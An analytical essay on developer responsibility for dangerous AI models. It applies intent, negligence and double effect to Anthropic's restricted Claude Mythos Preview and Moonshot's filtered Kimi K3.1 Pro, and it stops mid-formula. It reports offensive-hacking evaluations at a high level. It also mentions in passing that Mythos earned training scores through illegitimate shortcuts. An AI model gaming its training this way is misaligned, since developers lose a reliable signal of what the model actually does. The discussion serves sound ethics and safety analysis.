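# When an AI model turns out to be dangerous: developer responsibility, intent and good-faith safety effort

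## What it means to fault a developer

AI developers sometimes build a model that turns out to be able to do serious harm. Whether anyone is at fault, and for what, is a question about the people who built it. Philosophers and lawyers developed most of the tools for answering it long before such models existed. In the simplest case, a company trains a language model, a program that produces text and computer code, and its staff find in testing that it can break into computers. Nobody has used it to attack anyone yet. Has the company done something wrong?

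What it means to fault a developer depends partly on how a model acquires a dangerous skill. Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code, adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts well. They then train it further on demonstrations of good answers and on people's rankings of its outputs. They do not program its abilities one by one, and *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) notes that training sometimes produces behaviour that none of the contributors anticipated. Hacking is a plausible example, since a model that can write good code may also be able to spot bad code. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) cites an Anthropic model that showed advanced hacking ability although Anthropic had not specifically trained it for security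 work.

A group of governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts. It found that new capabilities are often "difficult to predict, even for developers" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*). Developers therefore discover many of a model's skills by running capability evaluations, which test the most it can do. For these tests, they often switch off the model's safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that normally stop it from doing harm.

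### What there is to judge

Saying "they built a hacking model" conflates at least four things. The first is the model's ability to do something that could cause serious harm, whether or not it ever does it. The second is the decision to train for that capability, if anyone made one. The third is the decision to release the model, and to whom. The fourth is containment, since a model can do damage during a test, or a thief can copy it, even if the developer hasn't released anything.

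A model's skill in computer security is, by itself, little basis for judging its developer, because the skill is dual use, meaning that it serves both protection and attack. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, points out that an attacker can exploit a flaw in a program and a defender who finds the same flaw can repair it. A company may therefore choose to train for the skill in order to help defenders. Developers also choose how to release and contain their models, and they can handle one of these choices well and another badly. A company that aimed for hacking skill may contain the resulting model carefully, while one that never aimed for it may still be at fault for releasing its model untested.

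Causing a harm, being answerable for it and deserving blame for it are also separate. If a burglar uses a model to rob a bank's customers, the developer is among the causes, since the robbery would have gone differently without the model. Being answerable means owing an explanation and having to help put things right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) attributes to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum the view that everyone connected to an outcome should be answerable in this way. She contrasts this with liability, where the aim is to find someone to blame and make pay, and everyone else may be excused once that person is found. On most accounts, a person deserves blame only if they caused the harm, could have known what the act might lead to and were free to act otherwise.

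### Four states of mind

How much blame someone deserves depends heavily on their state of mind. In 1962, the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* introduced a scale for criminal law that ranks four states of mind from most to least blameworthy: purpose (called intent here), knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Antill (2022) describes this scale as now dominant in the United States.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) has an everyday case that fits all four. John presses a button on a gym wall. It starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing still, and she falls and breaks an arm. Only John's state of mind differs between the four versions, while his action and Mary's injury stay the same.

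- Intent: John wants Mary to fall. Perhaps he hates her, or perhaps he bears her no grudge and wants her off the machine so that he can use it. Either way her fall is his aim or his chosen means. The statute on the New York State Senate's website speaks of a "conscious objective".
- Knowledge: John wants to check that the motor works. He sees Mary, is sure she will fall, and presses anyway. Her fall does nothing for him.
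- Recklessness: John cannot see the treadmill from where he stands. He knows that people often rest on it, thinks "somebody might be there", and presses without looking. In the New York wording he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk".
- Negligence: John takes the button for a light switch. A sign above it reads "Caution: activates treadmill", and he has not read it. The risk never enters his head, but it should have. The *Model Penal Code* requires a gross departure from the care of a reasonable person, while civil courts generally settle for less.

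In another version of the case, John is not at fault at all, because an electrician rewired the button overnight and told nobody. John still caused the broken arm, and decency may require him to call an ambulance, but it is hard to see what he should have done differently.

The same distinctions apply to a developer in John's place. A developer that builds a model so that its customers can extort money from hospitals intends the harm. A developer that is certain its model will be used for such attacks, and sells it anyway for the revenue, acts with knowledge. A developer is reckless if its own tests show that the model can break into company networks and it releases the model with weak safeguards, hoping that no one will misuse it. It is negligent if it never tested for that skill although a competent developer would have.

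It is easy to slide from "they meant to build the capability" to "they meant the harm". Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, sets out why this is a mistake. Let a be what Alice brings about on purpose and b something that a goes on to cause. Then the following inference fails:

(Alice means to cause a, and a causes b) → Alice means to cause b

The inference also fails for groups, because Alice and Bob may intend different things and together cause something neither of them intended. A company can therefore deliberately train a model to find software flaws without intending that anyone use it to break into a system. The company may still be at fault, but on the lesser grounds of knowledge, recklessness or negligence, where most of the serious disputes about developers belong.

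### When a foreseen harm is permissible

A developer of a capable coding model will usually foresee some misuse and not want it. May it go ahead? The oldest worked-out answer is the principle of double effect, usually credited to Thomas Aquinas, who used it to defend killing in self-defence. It permits some harms that a person foresees but does not intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the four conditions in Joseph Mangan's version of 1949, which in plainer words are these:

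1. The action is in itself good, or at least indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

The standard illustration of this principle compares two bombers. One bombs civilians to break the enemy's will. The other bombs a military target, knowing that the same number of civilians nearby will die. Under the principle, the first acts wrongly because he uses the deaths as a means to his goal, while the second may be acting permissibly.

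If a company releases a model that finds software flaws so that defenders can repair them, it meets the first three conditions. Publishing a tool is morally neutral in itself, the company wants repairs, and the repairs come from finding the flaws, not from anyone being robbed. A company that instead gives attackers the model early, hoping a wave of break-ins will frighten everyone into better security, fails the third condition. Its purpose may be just as public-spirited, but the break-ins are its means of achieving it.

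For the more ordinary company, the judgment then depends on proportion, which is largely a matter of how many flaws defenders will repair, how quickly, and how many attackers will exploit them first. A company can never justify harm merely by saying that it foresaw the harm but did not intend it. A doctor, for example, may not treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine merely because the death would be a side effect. Michael Walzer also requires people who foresee harm to accept some loss or risk to themselves in order to reduce it. A developer might have to launch later, or accept fewer customers because it gives access only to vetted defenders. Outsiders can sometimes check whether a company has accepted such losses, but they cannot check its intentions in the same way.

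The principle has well-known weaknesses. Critics ask how closely a harm must be tied to someone's means before it counts as part of them. A developer that sells to a known extortion gang could truthfully say that it wanted only the gang's money. The second and third conditions do not clearly rule out this sale, though the fourth surely does. T. M. Scanlon, whom Moschella cites while defending the principle, objects more radically that intent cannot by itself settle whether an act is permissible. Even if Scanlon is right, the developer's intent would still bear on what to think of the company and what to expect of it next year. Outside observers are poor judges of that intent, however, since experiments show that people more readily call a side effect intentional when they disapprove of it.

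### Not knowing what one should have found out

A developer who did not know what its model could do may be fully excused or may be at fault, depending on why it did not know. The philosopher Holly Smith coined the term "benighting act" for an act or omission that leaves someone ignorant of the wrong they later commit, such as throwing away an instruction booklet unread. A developer's benighting act might be skipping a capability evaluation, or stopping it when early results threaten the launch date. Most philosophers hold that such culpable ignorance excuses the later wrong only partly or not at all.

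Philosophers disagree about when ignorance is culpable. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, describes two rival views. According to volitionism, people are to blame for their ignorance only if they were aware that they had to inform themselves better. According to attributionism, they are to blame whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. Volitionism is much more lenient. If John threw the booklet away without a thought, his ignorance results from an act he did not know was wrong, so a volitionist has to look for something earlier to blame him for and may never find it.

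This dispute may not matter much for the largest developers. By February 2026, every member firm of the Frontier Model Forum had published a safety framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk, and such frameworks include testing models against set capability thresholds. A firm that has committed in writing to such testing can hardly claim that it never thought to do it. The dispute matters more for a small laboratory outside the Forum whose staff never thought about hacking. The volitionist would excuse them, while the attributionist would first ask whether they failed to think of it because they did not care.

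Philosophers disagree about how precisely someone must foresee a harm to be at fault for it. Some require a belief about the kind of event that occurred, while others require only a belief that someone might get hurt. The first requirement seems too strict for AI developers. No developer can name in advance the flaw that its model will find or the company that will suffer, so nearly every developer would escape blame. Here, a harm is foreseeable if a competent developer could have expected it given what was known at the time.

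The last few words of that definition matter because the standard changes over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a piece of code that copies itself, when worms were new. It spread much faster than he had expected. It is debatable whether he was negligent, but anyone who offered the same excuse today would get little sympathy. Likewise, a developer surprised by its model's hacking ability in 2023 has a better excuse than one surprised in late 2026.

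### Many hands

Hundreds of people contribute to a model, some of them at other companies, so a developer is not a single person like John. Ethicists of technology call the difficulty of assigning responsibility among so many people the problem of many hands. Their classic case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, contributing to three deaths. Investigators found software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up on accident reports, and they concluded that it was hard to blame any single person. Singhal thinks language models make the problem worse, because training combines the work of people who produce data, rank answers and write rules into a single model.

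Floridi's remedy is to start from the harmful outcome, trace everyone whose actions helped to cause it, and hold each of them fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, before making adjustments. Two Dutch court cases illustrate the default and an exception to it. Dutch traffic rules let two cyclists ride side by side. When a third joined them, the Supreme Court ruled in 1948 that all three were entirely responsible, because any of them could easily have put it right. On one river, three boats could moor side by side. When a fourth tied up, the court ruled in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible, because the other three could not easily have moved.

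Floridi calls it reasonable to object that the rule is unfair. He replies that some responsibility is tragic, and that in other cases the rule is tolerable if everyone knows it beforehand, as Dutch cyclists do. The rule is meant mainly to make people restrain one another, and only secondarily to punish them. He also concedes that it could make people too cautious to build anything.

Happe and colleagues raise a harder objection, that blame requires foresight and the power to prevent harm. They imagine someone who builds a security-testing tool around a language model, with the best safeguards available at the time. Later, a user swaps in a newer model, which gets past those safeguards in a way nobody could have anticipated. The toolmaker is still one of the causes, but blaming them would retroactively impose a duty from a time when they could neither have known of the danger nor stopped it.

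The objection seems right about blame, and Floridi's own example partly supports it, since the court excused three of the boats because they had no power to act. His proposal then holds only as a rule about who must answer for the harm and help repair it. Even that rule is incomplete, because, as *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* observes, calling responsibility distributed does not tell anyone how to distribute it. Singhal suggests going by each party's "knowledge, authority, and ability to intervene".

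A company that trains a model is usually more to blame for the harm it does than a toolmaker is for the misuse of a tool, because the company chose the training, could test the result, and decided to release it. If it publishes the model's parameters (known as open weights) so that anyone can run and alter the model, it knowingly gives up most of its power to prevent later misuse. That loss of control doesn't excuse the developer, just as being too drunk to steer doesn't excuse a driver who was sober when he started drinking.

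### Good faith and due care

A good-faith safety effort is a sincere attempt to prevent harm, shown by conduct as well as by statements. Due care is what a reasonable developer would have done. A sincere developer can still be negligent, because negligence depends on what the developer should have noticed. Yet people tend to treat evidence of good faith as evidence of due care, or the reverse.

In one case, a programmer wrote software to raise and lower a hospital X-ray device on a pole. He solved the problem as set and did not consider that a patient might be underneath. A technician later set the device to tabletop height while a patient was still there, and it crushed the patient to death. Nothing in the story suggests that the programmer was indifferent to patients, but he failed to ask a question his job required him to ask. AI developers who worry a great deal about safety can fail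 in the same way, for instance by running a dangerous test on a machine that someone forgot to disconnect from the internet.

A developer can also take reasonable care without acting in good faith. A company's managers might care only about lawsuits. They might hire outside testers because the insurer insists, delay a release because the lawyers are nervous, and restrict access because a scandal would hurt sales. They may well have taken every precaution that a reasonable developer would take, and if so, a charge of negligence against them should fail even if harm follows.

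The two questions therefore need different evidence. To judge due care, an investigator compares what the company did with what competent developers were doing at the time. To judge good faith, the investigator looks at what the company did when precaution was expensive and nobody outside was watching. The remedies also differ. A sincere but careless laboratory may need little more than better procedures and someone to check them. A careful but cynical one needs continued pressure from insurers, lawyers and the risk of scandal, because its care will probably last only as long as that pressure does.

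## Claude Mythos Preview: a general model that could hack

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a new general-purpose language model, and said that it would not put it on general sale. The model beat its predecessors at many kinds of work, but Anthropic held it back mainly because it was so good at breaking into software. The dispute is about whether Anthropic should have built such a model, and whether it then handled the model well.

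### What Anthropic reported

An attacker needs to find a vulnerability, a flaw in a program that someone could abuse, and then write an exploit, the code that abuses it. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but could rarely exploit them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Mythos Preview on flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control on another 29 attempts. The target was easier to attack than a real browser because the testers had left out the sandbox (a barrier that limits what a program can reach on the machine) and some other defences.

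The same team, who work for Anthropic, ran the models on roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause, from a basic crash (tier 1) to complete control of the program (tier 5). Opus 4.6 reached tier 3 once and never got higher, while Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a search that cost under $20,000. Before Mythos Preview, a shortage of expertise had protected a lot of bad software, so perhaps the most worrying result is that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit overnight and found a working one the next morning.

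Outside testers broadly confirmed the jump and found some limits. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving fast. The institute also found that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes further outside tests, in which the model completed a simulated attack on an undefended corporate network that would take an expert over ten hours. It found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

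Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, for defensive work. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It hoped eventually to offer models of this class to everyone, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. Within months it was selling one, Fable 5, to the public.

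### Were the warnings marketing?

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising it. Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, complains of a return to "building hype by claiming models are too dangerous to release". OpenAI set a precedent when it at first held back GPT-2, which turned out to be harmless. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, adds that the ability to find unknown flaws was not new. Anthropic had already announced that Opus 4.6 had found over 500 of them, and the new announcement mostly replaced "500" with "thousands". The score on one standard test had risen from 66.6% to 83.1%, which is an improvement but hardly a revolutionary one.

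Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, mostly of exploit-writing, into one index and plots it over time. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. According to Epoch AI, some sceptics had called the two models equal because they were using scores from an early version of Mythos Preview, or from tests on which both models were already near the maximum.

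The sceptics have a better case on finding flaws. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 large organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but Glasswing also paid for a lot of extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software, had already used several AI scanners on it, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. So Newport is probably right that the ability to find flaws was not new, but his argument does not apply to exploit-writing, where the improvement was large. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, name exploit-writing as a primary reason for the limited release.

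A true warning can still be good marketing, so none of this settles Anthropic's motive. Its decision to keep its best model off the general market for months is better evidence. This looks like a costly signal, meaning an act that a developer indifferent to safety would be unlikely to take. The $100 million in credits is weaker evidence than it sounds, because credits for a company's own product cost it less than their face value, and Anthropic planned to charge participants once the credits ran out. Anthropic also did more than it had promised, which is more telling than the credits. It states in a footnote that its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to hold the model back.

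That footnote also reflects badly on the policy. The risk summary that Anthropic wrote under it covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not hacking, and concludes that catastrophic risks "remain low". In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with refusing the power that a stock of secret exploits would have given it, but finds it alarming that the policy didn't catch the one danger that made release unthinkable. Anthropic adopted that version of the policy in February 2026, the same month its staff began using an early version of the model.

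### The claim that nobody trained it to hack

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". They attribute the skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy (working for long stretches without help). This is plausible, because the model finds a flaw much as a programmer fixes an ordinary bug. It reads code, guesses where it might break, runs the program to check, and tries again. A model that gets better at long debugging sessions should therefore get better at hacking too.

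Outsiders can't check the claim without a list of the tasks Anthropic used in the model's "substantial post-training and fine-tuning", and Anthropic hasn't published one. For the training before that stage, it lists the material only in broad categories: public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models.

There are reasons for doubt. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), published six months earlier, also described the hacking skills of the company's models as by-products of general progress. It then explained that the company no longer wanted to rely on by-products and had assigned researchers to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and patching vulnerabilities. The researchers avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploit-writing. An undated Anthropic job advertisement, *Research Engineer*, seeks staff for a "Cybersecurity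 RL" team. RL is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The team's stated purpose is defensive, and its work goes into "production training runs", though the advertisement names no models.

Beren, who has no inside information, suspects that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview directly on attacks. Hacking suits reinforcement learning almost perfectly, because checking whether a break-in worked is much easier than carrying one out, and there is endless software to practise on. He also points out that the gains were huge in hacking, substantial in software engineering and smaller in most other areas, whereas he thinks a general improvement would have been more even. Anthropic could have turned the hacking tests it already ran for safety into training exercises.

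Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, allows a rough comparison, because Anthropic said it had deliberately kept hacking tasks out of that model's training. Quartz (2026) reports the company's results, in which Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, against 80% for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. But Opus 5 turned them into working exploits in only 4 of the challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. A model with strong general skills therefore seems to need little or no targeted training to find flaws. Writing exploits seems to need something more, which could be targeted training or just a larger model, since Opus 5 is the cheaper product.

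Anthropic's statement may also be literally true but leave out a good deal. If the company trained Mythos Preview to find and patch flaws, as it had trained Sonnet 4.5, and the model learned to write exploits as a result, then nobody explicitly trained it to write them. Training can also reinforce hacking unintentionally. Anthropic reports that the model sometimes earned its score in training through illegitimate shortcuts, and any shortcut that bypassed a restriction would have slightly reinforced breaking in.

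The answer matters little for judging intent, because a developer can train a model in a skill without intending its misuse. It matters more for judging whether Anthropic was candid and whether it could plausibly have been surprised by the model's hacking ability.

### What Anthropic could have expected

Anthropic had plenty of warning that its models were learning to hack. One of its regular tests is Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, solved 35.9% of them within ten attempts each. By October, Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5%, and Anthropic wrote that AI's effect on security had reached an "inflection point". By then it had also caught criminals using Claude. In February 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had found its 500 flaws without specialised instructions.

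Anthropic can fairly answer that exploit-writing was different. Opus 4.6 almost never managed it, and only a month before the Mythos announcement the company had publicly said that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. By Epoch AI's estimate, a developer who extended the trend line from 2025 would have expected a model as capable as Mythos towards the end of 2026, so the skill should not have been a surprise, even though it
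arrived early.

That is enough to make misuse foreseeable in the ordinary sense, which doesn't require a competent developer to know the exact month. Anthropic therefore can't plead ignorance, and mostly doesn't try to. It also doesn't look negligent in the way a developer that never tests would. Before letting staff use an early version widely, it held the model back for 24 hours of checks, a step it had never taken before. It admits to finding oversights late in its evaluations that could have led it to underestimate the model, and early versions misbehaved during internal use. But a company that foresees a danger and goes ahead needs a justification, and the doctrine of double effect bears on whether it has one.

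### Applying double effect

Anthropic built the model and then gave it to about fifty organisations, and these two acts need separate judgements. The first condition of double effect, that the act itself be good or indifferent, is easy to grant for both, because writing better code and repairing code are useful.

The second condition is that the company does not intend the harm. Anthropic had working exploits for every major operating system and browser, but it reported flaws to the people who could fix them, so there is little reason to think it wanted break-ins.

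Anthropic also meets the third condition, that the harm not be the means to the benefit, even though exploits are part of the method. The testers ask the model for a bug report with a working exploit, which proves that the flaw is real. This proof is a large part of the model's value to defenders, who otherwise waste days on false alarms. But an exploit that runs inside an isolated test machine hurts nobody, and a criminal's attack on a hospital would contribute nothing to Glasswing.

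There is a strong case that the limited release was proportionate. Carlini and colleagues report thousands of vulnerabilities that the model rated high or critical. Human experts checked 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Palo Alto Networks, a security company and launch partner, said that Mythos Preview and similar models had done a year's worth of its attack testing in under three weeks. The release also carried a risk of leaks, and at least one group did get unauthorised access to the model through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. Apart from tighter control of vendors, it is hard to think of a change that would have much reduced this risk while still getting the vulnerabilities repaired.

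Building the model is harder to defend, because Anthropic may have had a less dangerous way to get much of the same benefit. Carlini and colleagues tell defenders without access that Opus 4.6 found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked, and that many projects could find hundreds by running models already on sale. Anthropic could have spent the $100 million on running those models. It could also have tried to build a model that finds flaws without being so good at exploiting them. Opus 5 later came fairly close to this. ITPro also quotes Anthropic as saying that it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" hacking skills while training Opus 4.7, the first model it released after Glasswing began.

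Anthropic has two replies. The first is that a model that cannot write exploits is a worse defender, since it can't prove which flaws are real or detect when several minor ones add up to a serious one. Epoch AI supports this, suggesting that the model's advantage probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. The second is that nobody could have been sure such a split was achievable before Opus 5, which arrived three months after the announcement. Both replies have some force, but the first shows only that the ability to write exploits makes AI-assisted repair faster and more convenient. That extra benefit, not the whole benefit of AI-assisted repair, should be weighed against the added danger. On the evidence so far, Anthropic passes the test for how it released the model, but its case for building it in that form is contestable. That case becomes much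 stronger if somebody else was about to build it anyway.

### Defenders, attackers and everyone else

Proportion also depends on when the gains and losses occur. Carlini and colleagues compare the model to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input to see what breaks. When fuzzers were new, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws, and attackers did. Fuzzers are now a standard defensive tool. The team expects language models to go the same way, with defenders ahead in the long run because they can fix code before they release it. It concedes that attackers could have the advantage in the short run.

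The short run is dangerous partly because patches reveal the flaws they fix. When a software maker publishes a patch, anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. A skilled researcher used to need days or weeks to turn that knowledge into an exploit. Mythos Preview did it without human help, in one complicated case in under a day and for under $2,000. Organisations often take weeks or months to install a patch. A wave of patches therefore protects organisations that install them quickly, but it will expose the slower ones once attackers have comparable models. At the time of the announcement, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found.

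Most organisations that are slow to secure their systems are not in Glasswing. Just Security names schools, hospitals and utilities that can't afford good defences or that run old systems that no longer get patches. It expects many of them to move to services run by a few large companies with early access, which might make them safer but would concentrate a great deal of responsibility in those companies. Governments outside the United States also had little access, and European allies were asking why a private American company should decide who gets it. Open-source projects did better because Anthropic invited some to join and gave money to others.

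More access to the model would not fix all of this. In CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), Georgetown University researchers Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn argue that AI companies can find flaws and write patches, but that it is harder to install those patches on fragile, understaffed systems that have to run continuously, such as those of critical infrastructure. They want governments to take charge of installation, because an AI company has no incentive beyond limiting its own liability and embarrassment. Their argument is fair, but it also means that Anthropic could foresee that its patches would reach some people late or never. In October 2026 Anthropic replaced Glasswing with a programme of three access tiers to which qualifying security professionals can apply, which is of little use to a rural hospital with no security staff.

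### Would someone else have built it?

The most common defence of building dangerous models is the replaceability argument, that others would soon have built the same thing anyway. For Mythos Preview it can be set out like this:

1. If Anthropic had not built a model with these skills, another developer would have done so soon.
2. Attackers would then have got hold of such skills at about the same time as they will now.
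3. Anthropic's decision therefore adds little to the harm.
4. Because Anthropic is more careful than the likely alternative, defenders get a head start that they would not otherwise have had.
5. So it was permissible for Anthropic to build the model, and perhaps better than abstaining.

The evidence for the first premise is fairly good. Anthropic wrote in April that it would "not be long" before such skills spread, possibly to less careful developers. The website Yaabot gives the company's estimate as 6 to 18 months, and gentic.news' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports the chief executive's prediction that China would match the model within 12 months. These are secondhand reports of forecasts by an interested party, but people with no stake in Anthropic say similar things. Beren expected existing open-weight models to reach similar skills within about a year, given the right training. Ji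 and Lohn point to GPT-5.5 and to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, which early research suggested might already match Mythos in security work.

How much the argument proves depends on the calendar. Suppose that without Anthropic another company would have reached the same level seven months later, which is Epoch AI's distance from the trend, and would have sold the model to everyone at once. Attackers and defenders would then both have started in month seven. With Glasswing, defenders start in month zero. If attackers still start in month seven, defenders have gained seven months and nobody has lost anything. If Anthropic's success spurs its rivals and attackers start in month four, Glasswing's partners still have a four-month lead, but a hospital outside the programme faces the attacks three months sooner and has gained only whatever patches it managed to install.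 (The seven months are a rough guide at best, because Anthropic's own earlier models helped to set the trend.)

One objection is that the argument excuses everyone. OpenAI can say that Anthropic would have built it, Anthropic can say the same of OpenAI, and Z.ai can point to both. If every excuse is valid, nobody is at fault for a harm that the developers caused together. A locksmith who sells skeleton keys to burglars is still at fault even if the shop across the road would have sold them. Under Floridi's rule about the cyclists, each developer is likewise answerable because each could have stopped.

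A defender of Anthropic can accept this and rely on the fourth premise. The locksmith does what his competitor would have done, whereas Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to people fixing security flaws. Replaceability then excuses only a developer that does better than its likely replacement, and the restricted release is evidence that Anthropic did. This reply works, but it makes the excuse depend on what the developer does later. Laboratories tend to believe they are more careful than their rivals, and one that builds first for that reason has to stay careful after its rivals start selling their own models.

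The other serious objection is that the argument helps make its own first premise true, because developers race when they expect others to race. Beren thinks the really dangerous information is how well training on attacks works, rather than the model's parameters, and that any competitor could guess this from the announcement. He worries that hacking will become one more benchmark on which laboratories compete. Just Security expects the announcement to push Chinese companies to catch up by any means available, including distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of a better one.

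Against this, Beren himself concedes that the success was no surprise, and OpenAI was close behind. Keeping the model from the public also kept its outputs from anyone who wanted to distil them. How much the announcement changed depends partly on whether Anthropic's statement about training is true. If hacking skill follows from better coding, every laboratory that improves its coding model will get it, and an announcement changes little. If it takes deliberate training on attacks, each laboratory must choose whether to do that training, and Anthropic's example makes the choice easier. The Opus 5 results suggest that finding flaws mostly follows from better coding, but that exploiting them may take deliberate training. Replaceability is therefore weakest as a defence of the exploit-writing, the skill that led Anthropic to hold the model back.

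## Kimi K3.1 Pro: taking hacking material out of training

On 23 October 2026 the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, and promised to publish its weights within two weeks. Anthropic had called its own model's hacking skill a by-product, but outsiders could not check this. Moonshot ran a comparison that bears on the claim, training one version of its model with security material and one without. It measured how well each could write exploits and released the one that was worse at it.

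### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, then trained it much further to make K3.1 Pro. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains" at once. As this training grew, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company traced the improvement to security tasks among the reinforcement-learning exercises and to security content scattered through the general data for mid-training, a stage between the first broad training on text and the later training on tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

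Maier comments that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. That is hard to reconcile with the security tasks, since somebody must have chosen them and set up training to reward success. The tasks may have been defensive exercises, but a company that trains a model on such exercises still wants it to gain some security skill, so what Moonshot removed was at least partly deliberate.

Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test of exploit development. The tasks use recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software, such as the Linux kernel (the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet) and Node.js (a program that runs JavaScript on servers), with the usual defences switched on. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It succeeds if it makes the program run code of an attacker's choice within three attempts. The version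 trained with security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the older K3's score as 33.3%.

### Why most of the skill survived

Developers generally filter text by running a small model over every document to estimate how likely it is to concern a forbidden topic, then dropping those that score above a threshold. A high threshold lets through a lot of hacking material, but lowering it also removes useful programming text, because many documents are both. For example, a model trained on a bug report that explains why a program crashes when someone enters a very long name learns to write sturdier code, but also learns where code breaks. Hacking material is easier to remove from reinforcement learning, because each exercise is a separate item with its own automatic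 check, and the developer can delete it.

Some of the surviving skill may therefore have leaked through the filter. K3.1 Pro also started with some of it, because it was built from K3, which could solve a third of the tasks. The removal Maier describes covered mid-training and reinforcement learning, but not the broad training that came first.

Most of the rise probably came from improvement on long tasks, because K3 already knew a good deal about security but struggled to sustain long tasks. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, found K3 strong on short, bounded tasks such as browser exploitation and certificate forgery. But when British and American government testers ran it through a simulated attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5, according to results on the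 website of the US standards agency NIST. Moonshot then trained the model heavily on long coding jobs. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that its score in independent testing on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of such work, rose from 13% to 67%. A model that has learned to keep trying, read error messages and revise its code will also get further with an exploit, and no filter for security topics would remove the coding material that taught it these skills.

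Moonshot's released model, trained without the security exercises, still writes exploits more than twice as often as its predecessor. This complicates the results from Claude Opus 5, which suggested that writing exploits, unlike finding flaws, might need targeted training. The two results don't flatly contradict each other, because the tests differ and Moonshot's includes a hint. A good part of the ability to write exploits probably comes with general coding ability, and targeted training adds to it.

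### How much choice the figures leave

Without the filter, the score would have risen 57.2 points, from 33.3% to 90.5%. The filter reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth.

That fraction probably understates the filter's effect, because three attempts per task push high scores close together. Suppose, unrealistically, that every task is equally hard and that attempts are independent. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance s of solving a task within three is

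s = 1 − (1 − p)³

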